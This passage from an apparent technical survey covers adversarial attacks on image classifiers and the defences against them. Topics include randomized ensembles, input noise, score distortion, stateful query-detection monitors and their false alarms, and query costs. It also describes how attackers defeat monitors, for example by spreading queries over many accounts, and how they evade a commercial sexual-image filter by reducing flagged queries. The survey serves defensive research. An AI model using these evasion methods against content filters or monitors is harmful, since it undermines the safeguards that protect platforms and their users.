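Fixing the noise reduced robustness only slightly in most of their white-box tests. Smoothing did equally well with fixed and fresh noise once it used about five copies, which suggests that its robustness came from combining nearby points rather than from randomness. The exception was DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. An attacker could easily average over three known patterns, so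 part of the 88% may reflect a weak attack.

### Ensembles that pick a random member

Running one ensemble member per query takes much less compute than running them all, and early tests suggested it was also more robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that those tests had used a poor attack.

The attacks in those tests followed the gradient of the members' average loss. Suppose one member is correct when x₁ is below 1, the other is correct when x₂ is below 1, and the attacker starts at (0, 0) with an ℓ₂ budget of 1.2. The average gradient points diagonally, so the attack stops at about (0.85, 0.85) and fools neither member. Moving to (1.2, 0) would have fooled the first member, and the system would then be wrong whenever it picked that member.

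The ARC attack goes through the ensemble's members in turn, starting with the one the system picks most often. It adds a step towards the current member's nearest decision boundary, and keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. ARC was tested on pairs made up of an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on the first one's adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

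| Test | First network alone | Random pair, average gradient | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The apparent gain of 11 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 5. The pair did best with no randomness, when the system always picked the first network.

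Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly classified about 87% of the images built to fool another. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.36% under the older attack and 14.88% under ARC. If ARC had fooled only one network at a time, well over half of the answers would have been correct, so it must often have found a single change that fooled two or all three.

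ARC needs the members' gradients, so these results don't show how many queries an outsider would need. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for random choice to be useful, and proposes a training method for randomized ensembles.

### Noise on the input

Random Noise Defense, from 2021, adds Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it. A score-based attacker compares two scores to see whether a change helped, and the noise can easily shift the scores by more than the difference between them. More noise confuses the attacker more, but it causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

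*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) compared this defence with two alternatives: cropping the image at random and resizing it, or rotating it by up to 10 degrees. All the networks had adversarial training. Square Attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, ran for up to 10,000 steps and averaged 10 or 50 answers at each step.

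| Test | Answers averaged by attacker | Copies combined by defender | No randomness | Noise | Crop | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10 | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50 | 1 | 36.1% | 37.4% | 26.4% | 39.0% |

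Averaging did not completely defeat these defences. With up to 500,000 queries per image, accuracy was still 10 points higher with noise than with no randomness. On the other CIFAR-10 network, where the attacker averaged only 10 answers, the gap was 21 points. Because the networks differ, it is hard to say how much of the difference between the two gaps came from the extra averaging.

Some of the remaining protection may come from the attack's design. The attack stores the lowest average score so far and accepts only changes that score lower, so one average that is low by chance can make it reject real improvements. An attacker could avoid this by occasionally measuring the current image again.

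The last two rows suggest that much of the benefit comes from combining many copies, which makes the final answer less random. With a single copy, noise added only 1.3 points and random cropping did worse than no cropping. The single-copy figures include lucky errors that might not happen again, but such errors are enough for a persistent attacker.

On ImageNet, noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 61.6% to 56.7%, while cropping lowered it to 59.9%. Combining 50 copies also requires running the network 50 times per answer.

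### PredCoin

Label-only attacks depend on queries close to the decision boundary. In *PredCoin*, Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2020) try to recognise those queries and randomise the answers. A small second network uses the three highest probabilities to predict whether an input is part of an attack. If so, the system returns the second most likely label half of the time. This is the case where r is one half and the average label does not indicate a direction.

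PredCoin was tested against four label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and Sign Flip. With 50,000 queries on ImageNet, it raised HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ change from 0.006 to 0.122, which is clearly visible. On CIFAR-10, the median rose from 0.006 to 0.043. PredCoin made classification about 22% slower on CIFAR-10 and 9% slower on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on ImageNet, because some of these images also lie near a boundary.

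Guo and colleagues also designed attacks against PredCoin. Trying to evade the second network mostly failed, because only about 6% of the attacker's random steps could be adjusted to get past it. Repeating each query worked much better, and PredCoin stopped working at about five repeats. If the system is flipping a coin, five identical queries all return the same label only one time in 16, so the attacker can usually tell. The resulting images fooled the system only half the time, but an attacker who can resubmit an image needs two attempts on average.

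To fix this, they replace the coin flip with a calculation on the input. The system adds up the outputs of the network's first layer and swaps the label if the last digit of the total is even. This largely restored the protection against identical repeats. They did not test near-copies, which would change the last digit and so make the swap effectively random again.

### Dashed Line Defense

Other defences distort the scores without changing the label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, makes the margin appear to rise when it is falling. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that an attacker can respond by reversing direction whenever progress stops. This cut the accuracy of one ImageNet network defended by AAA's simplest version from 73.4% to 22.2%.

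Their own defence switches back and forth between a rising and a falling line. It divides the margin into intervals of length τ. If the true margin is a distance t above the bottom of its interval, the system reports one of these values, measured from the same point:

- **Upper line:** hτ + (1 − h)t
- **Lower line:** hτ − ht

Narrow alternating stripes of t determine which line applies. With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker who is making steady progress would see this:

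| True margin | Line | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | upper | 3.879 |
| 2.85 | lower | 0.945 |
| 2.70 | upper | 3.690 |
| 2.58 | lower | 1.026 |

After reaching 2.85, the attacker rejects both of the better images because their reported margins are higher. For a version that picks the line by coin flip, Fu and colleagues prove that if no step changes the true margin by 0.5 or more, an ordinary search has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of success, even with unlimited queries. But the proof covers only searches that reject every step that raises the reported margin.

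They therefore tested Square Attack with four rules for accepting changes, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These are the accuracies for WideResNet-50:

| Rule | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Accept half of the setbacks | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
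| Accept fewer setbacks over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

Dashed Line has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. However, the attack rule that produced that figure left accuracy at 58.1% even with no defence. It is therefore a poor attack, and the 60.9% is little evidence of how accurate the model would be under a good one.

An attacker who knows τ and h can do better than any of the four rules by using the formulas to undo the distortion. In the lowest interval, reported margins below 1.8 can come only from the lower line and those above 1.8 only from the upper line. A reported margin of 0.945, for instance, means a true margin of (1.8 − 0.945)/0.3 = 2.85. The higher intervals work the same way and don't overlap, so one query is enough to recover the true margin. The protection therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret,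 and an attacker might be able to estimate them from the pattern of jumps.

The defence adds almost no computing time and never changes a label, but it makes the scores much less useful. With two classes, true margins of 2.97 and 2.85 both correspond to a confidence of about 95%, but the system would report 98% for one and 72% for the other.

### Gradient Confusion

Gradient Confusion uses the defender's access to the network to compute the true gradient of the margin for each query, then looks for nearby probabilities that would lead an attacker in a different direction. It keeps the top label and limits how far the probabilities can move. Because the distortion is the same every time, averaging doesn't remove it. The method needs a gradient, so a voting ensemble could not use it without a smooth substitute for the vote.

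*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports tests with four score-based attacks, each limited to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, the rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, though AAA did better at 26.7%. Gradient Confusion did not reduce accuracy, but it made classification about 15% slower.

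On ten ImageNet photographs, the angle between the false direction and the true one ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees. A small step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the true one still goes downhill, so an attacker following the false direction would make progress, only more slowly. At 50 degrees, a small random step would mislead the attacker about 28% of the time.

The paper also reports two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers per query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. Because the defence is deterministic, the ten answers were identical and averaging them only wasted queries. The other attack reversed direction when stuck and succeeded on 30.1%. Neither was a strong test, since the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%.

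### Slower attacks or fewer adversarial examples?

Dashed Line and Gradient Confusion return the same label as the undefended network on every input, so they can't remove any adversarial examples. Neither evaluation included a label-only attack, and Fu and colleagues say their defence neither helps nor harms against one. RayS needs a median of 370 queries against Inception-v3 at the same budget, well within the 2,500 allowed in the Dashed Line tests, so an attacker could ignore the false scores and use only the labels.

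Defences that change the labels are harder to classify. Combining a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image can correct some wrong answers, and randomised smoothing can provide a proof of this for some inputs. The benefit remains when the noise is fixed and public. Picking a random ensemble member corrects none of the members' errors, and PredCoin adds new errors near the decision boundary.

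One way to tell the two effects apart is to give the attacker the true scores, or full access to the system, and measure robust accuracy again. Any protection that disappears was only slowing the search. Slowing the search can still be useful. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 500,000 queries, the limit in the noise tests, would cost about $1,200 per image. But a defence that raised the cost of the median RayS attack tenfold would bring it to only about $9, so the defence's value depends on whether anything else limits the attacker's queries.

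## Do query limits and monitoring help?

Query limits and monitoring can make attacks slower and more expensive, whether or not the attacker knows the ensemble's members. Unlike hiding the members, they restrict the attacker's search directly, by capping the number of queries or refusing suspicious ones. Monitoring also requires no information about how many models the ensemble contains or how they vote.

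Query limits and monitoring protect only against attacks that need queries. Someone who has copies of the ensemble's members can build an adversarial example offline and send it once. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first monitor designed to catch query-based attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that the model's weights stay private and suggest adding a separate defence against transfer attacks. An ensemble of public models would break that assumption if the attacker worked out which models it used.

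### What a query costs

Ilyas and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a million queries to Clarifai cost about $2,400. A year later, Chen and colleagues quoted $1.50 per thousand queries for Google Cloud Vision, or $1,500 per million, with a limit of 1,800 queries per minute for each user. The table applies the Google price and limit to attacks published between 2018 and 2025.

| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Queries | Cost | Shortest time |
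|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong label | 24 | $0.04 | 1 second |
| RayS | one label | any wrong label | 370 | $0.56 | 12 seconds |
| Square Attack | all scores | one chosen label | 2,859 | $4.29 | 1.6 minutes |
| ARS-OPT | one label | one chosen label | about 10,000 | $15 | 6 minutes |
| NES with substitute score | one label | one chosen label | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

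Only the oldest label-only attack is expensive at these prices, which have probably changed since 2019. HopSkipJump, another older method, would cost $30 to $36 against an undefended network, based on the 20,000 to 24,000 queries reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

A much stricter rate limit would slow these attacks. With a cap of 100 queries a day, the median RayS attack would take four days. But an attacker with four accounts could finish in one, and the cap would affect every customer with more than 100 images to classify.

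### How a monitor recognises an attack

Query attacks usually send many slightly altered copies of one image. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and looks for these near-copies. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the general procedure:

1. Convert the new input into a compact summary.
2. Compare it with the stored summaries of earlier queries, then store it too.
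3. If it is too similar to them, reject the query or ban the account.
4. Otherwise, run the model and return its answer.

This check suits ensembles because it happens once per query, before any member runs. The defender avoids running all n members for each rejected query.

Detectors differ mainly in how they summarize queries, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a small rotation changes many of them. Chen and colleagues instead trained a network to turn each image into 256 numbers, with similar numbers for images that look alike. Their detector measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If that distance falls below a threshold, the system cancels the account.

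On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries to produce one targeted adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. A label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its record after each detection. An attacker would therefore have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

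*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster comparison. It rounds each pixel value, on the scale of 0 to 255, in steps of 50 and slides a window along the rounded values. It converts the contents of each window into a hash, a number that changes completely if any value in the window changes. The 50 largest hashes form the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

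The rounding makes the fingerprint insensitive to tiny changes. Ordinary NES noise moves a pixel value by about 0.2 steps on average, so it rarely changes the level a value rounds to. Roughly nine in ten windows of 20 values would keep the same hash.

On ImageNet, Blacklight detected four of five attacks within an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within an average of 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

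### Missed attacks and false alarms

A looser similarity threshold catches more attacks but rejects more ordinary queries. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an unusually large perturbation budget of 0.2. Lowering the threshold from more than 25 matching hashes to more than 15 raised the share of Boundary Attacks caught from 40% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate from about zero to 0.74%. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly reject about 7,400 of them.

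Those rates come from collections of unrelated photographs, but real customers often send similar images. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee and colleagues mixed camera stills into their test and compared Blacklight with their own detector. These are averages over five attacks on ImageNet:

| Detector | Attack queries caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
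| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate inconsistently, once as the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags and once as the share of flagged queries that are ordinary. Its figures are therefore more useful for comparing the detectors than for predicting how many customers would be affected.

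After finding a group of similar queries, their detector also checks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Scores for camera stills should vary more independently. The stills in the table's test were in random order, which would hide any trend, but the detector also raised no false alarms on 100 sequences of successive stills.

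The second check has its own threshold, a p-value below which the system treats a trend as real. On sequences of 15 queries, a threshold of 0.01 caught 52% of attacks with no false alarms. Raising it to 0.025 caught every attack with 2% false alarms. A threshold of 0.05 still caught every attack, but false alarms rose to 5%. For a voting ensemble, the vote share might change too rarely to show a trend, so the defender might need to track the members' average probability instead.

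False alarms can also cause wrong answers. AdvQDet, a recent detector, responds to a suspicious query by returning the label it gave to the most similar earlier image. If it confuses two ordinary images from different classes, the customer gets the wrong label. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, measured how often traffic signs triggered such a match:

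| Sign | False alarms, similarity threshold 0.90 | False alarms, similarity threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |

Speed-limit signs differ only in their numbers, so they can look like near-copies to the detector while meaning different things to a driver.

### What several accounts do

Banning accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something like a phone number or a credit card. Every new account can make about 50 queries before their detector can flag it, which mattered less when attacks needed tens of thousands. When Feng and colleagues attacked the same detector in 2023, HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts on average, SurFree (another label-only attack) needed three, and Square Attack needed two. SurFree and Square Attack needed fewer partly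 because they accepted any wrong label.

Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help the attacker. *MalProtect* (2023), a detector for attacks on malware classifiers, also pools its users' queries for this reason. But two unrelated customers who upload the same popular picture could trigger a false alarm.

A shared record also needs storage, but a million Blacklight fingerprints take up only about 2 GB. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the record about once a day. They calculated that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would need about three years with the fastest attack they tested. MalProtect avoids full resets by dropping only its oldest queries.

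### How far adaptive attackers recovered

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who disguised their queries to look less alike. The best of these attacks succeeded on 76% of images and triggered an average of 97 detections, about a third as many as the ordinary Boundary Attack. The researchers estimated that avoiding detection altogether could raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

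Feng and colleagues found a much larger recovery in attack success when they tested four detectors, including Blacklight, with attacks that adapt to the detector's behaviour. For every combination of detector and dataset they tested, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the success rate of targeted NES rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. That is close to the median of 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues needed against a different, undefended network, so the detector may have added few queries. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries cost $1 to $18.

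These attacks worked partly because each rejection gives the attacker information about the detector. Changing Blacklight's settings did not solve the problem.

### Newer detectors

Later detectors look at more than individual pairs of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing pairs causes false alarms when ordinary images happen to match, and that attackers can learn to stay just below a fixed similarity threshold. Its detector, QPA, links similar queries into a graph and examines the whole group. GWAD examines the changes between consecutive queries, and AdvQDet compares images using a version of CLIP trained to recognise altered copies.

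All three reported that none of Feng's adaptive attacks succeeded. Ali and colleagues, who also ran the random-cropping tests, attacked these defenses with other methods. Their attacker could see the scores and, against QPA and AdvQDet, could restart several times with new random choices.

| Detector | Dataset | Success, budget 0.05 | Success, budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | not tested |
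| QPA | ImageNet | 67.5% | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet | ImageNet | 39.0% | 75.5% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | ImageNet | 21.5% | 49.0% |

AdvQDet held up best, especially when combined with random cropping. At a budget of 0.05, an ordinary Square Attack fooled it on only 4.5% of images, each time on the first query. Monitoring for repeated queries can't prevent a first-query success, because there is no earlier query to compare it with.

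Lee and colleagues report that Feng's method never succeeded within 50,000 queries against the similarity check in their 2026 detector. But they attacked only 20 images from each dataset, and their version of the method may have been weak. Their version also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% of images with HopSkipJump and 98% with the Boundary Attack.

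Detection can also be too slow. The 2026 detector identified attacks on ImageNet within about 45 queries on average, but the median untargeted Square Attack on Inception-v3 needed only 24. Many such attacks could therefore finish before the detector identified them. With a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, the median rises to 391 queries, which gives the detector much more time.

The researchers tested these detectors on single networks. The similarity checks should work the same way in front of an ensemble, since they examine only the inputs. A defender who runs an ensemble could also watch for accounts with many close votes. Lee and colleagues describe a similar method for single networks, which looks for queries where the top two probabilities are nearly equal. They warn that this method may react too late, because an attacker who reaches the decision boundary is already close to success.

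### When some queries cost more than others

The total number of queries can be misleading when the target is a filter for prohibited content. Uploading an acceptable picture costs almost nothing, but uploading one that the filter blocks can lead to a ban. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in a prohibited class. They write the attacker's cost as

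cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where each Q is a number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

Existing attacks send many flagged queries because they repeatedly test both sides of the decision boundary. Every method tested against ResNet-50 had at least half of its queries flagged. RayS needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. Score-based attacks usually do worse because they start from the prohibited image, and nearly every query is flagged until one succeeds.

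An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more acceptable ones. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 evenly spaced points between an acceptable image and a prohibited one. A binary search takes about ten queries, around half of them flagged. Testing the points in order from the acceptable side could take 1,000 queries, but only the last would be flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues applied this idea to RayS and tested it with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of sexual images. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for the changes to be noticeable. They then estimated how many accounts an attacker would need if each could have seven flagged queries, the number at which Facebook's rules impose a one-day restriction.

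| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS with fewer flagged queries | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The second version sends 86 more queries but 93 fewer flagged ones, so it is cheaper whenever c_flagged is more than about 0.92 times c₀. The trade is much worse for attacks that limit the ℓ₂ size of the change. The version with the fewest flagged queries cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these attacks for ignoring the cost of ordinary queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones.

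Even the reduced query counts may be too high to escape notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then slow the account, block it or have a person review it. But this applies only where the system has a reason to treat some inputs as misconduct. A general image-labelling service has no prohibited class, so an attacker who tries to turn "skiing" into "dog" breaks no content rule.

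Adding stateful detection to a filter makes the attacker's task harder, because avoiding flagged queries means sending more acceptable images that closely resemble each other, which is the pattern stateful detectors are designed to find. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test such a detector, so they don't show how much harder the combination would make an attack.
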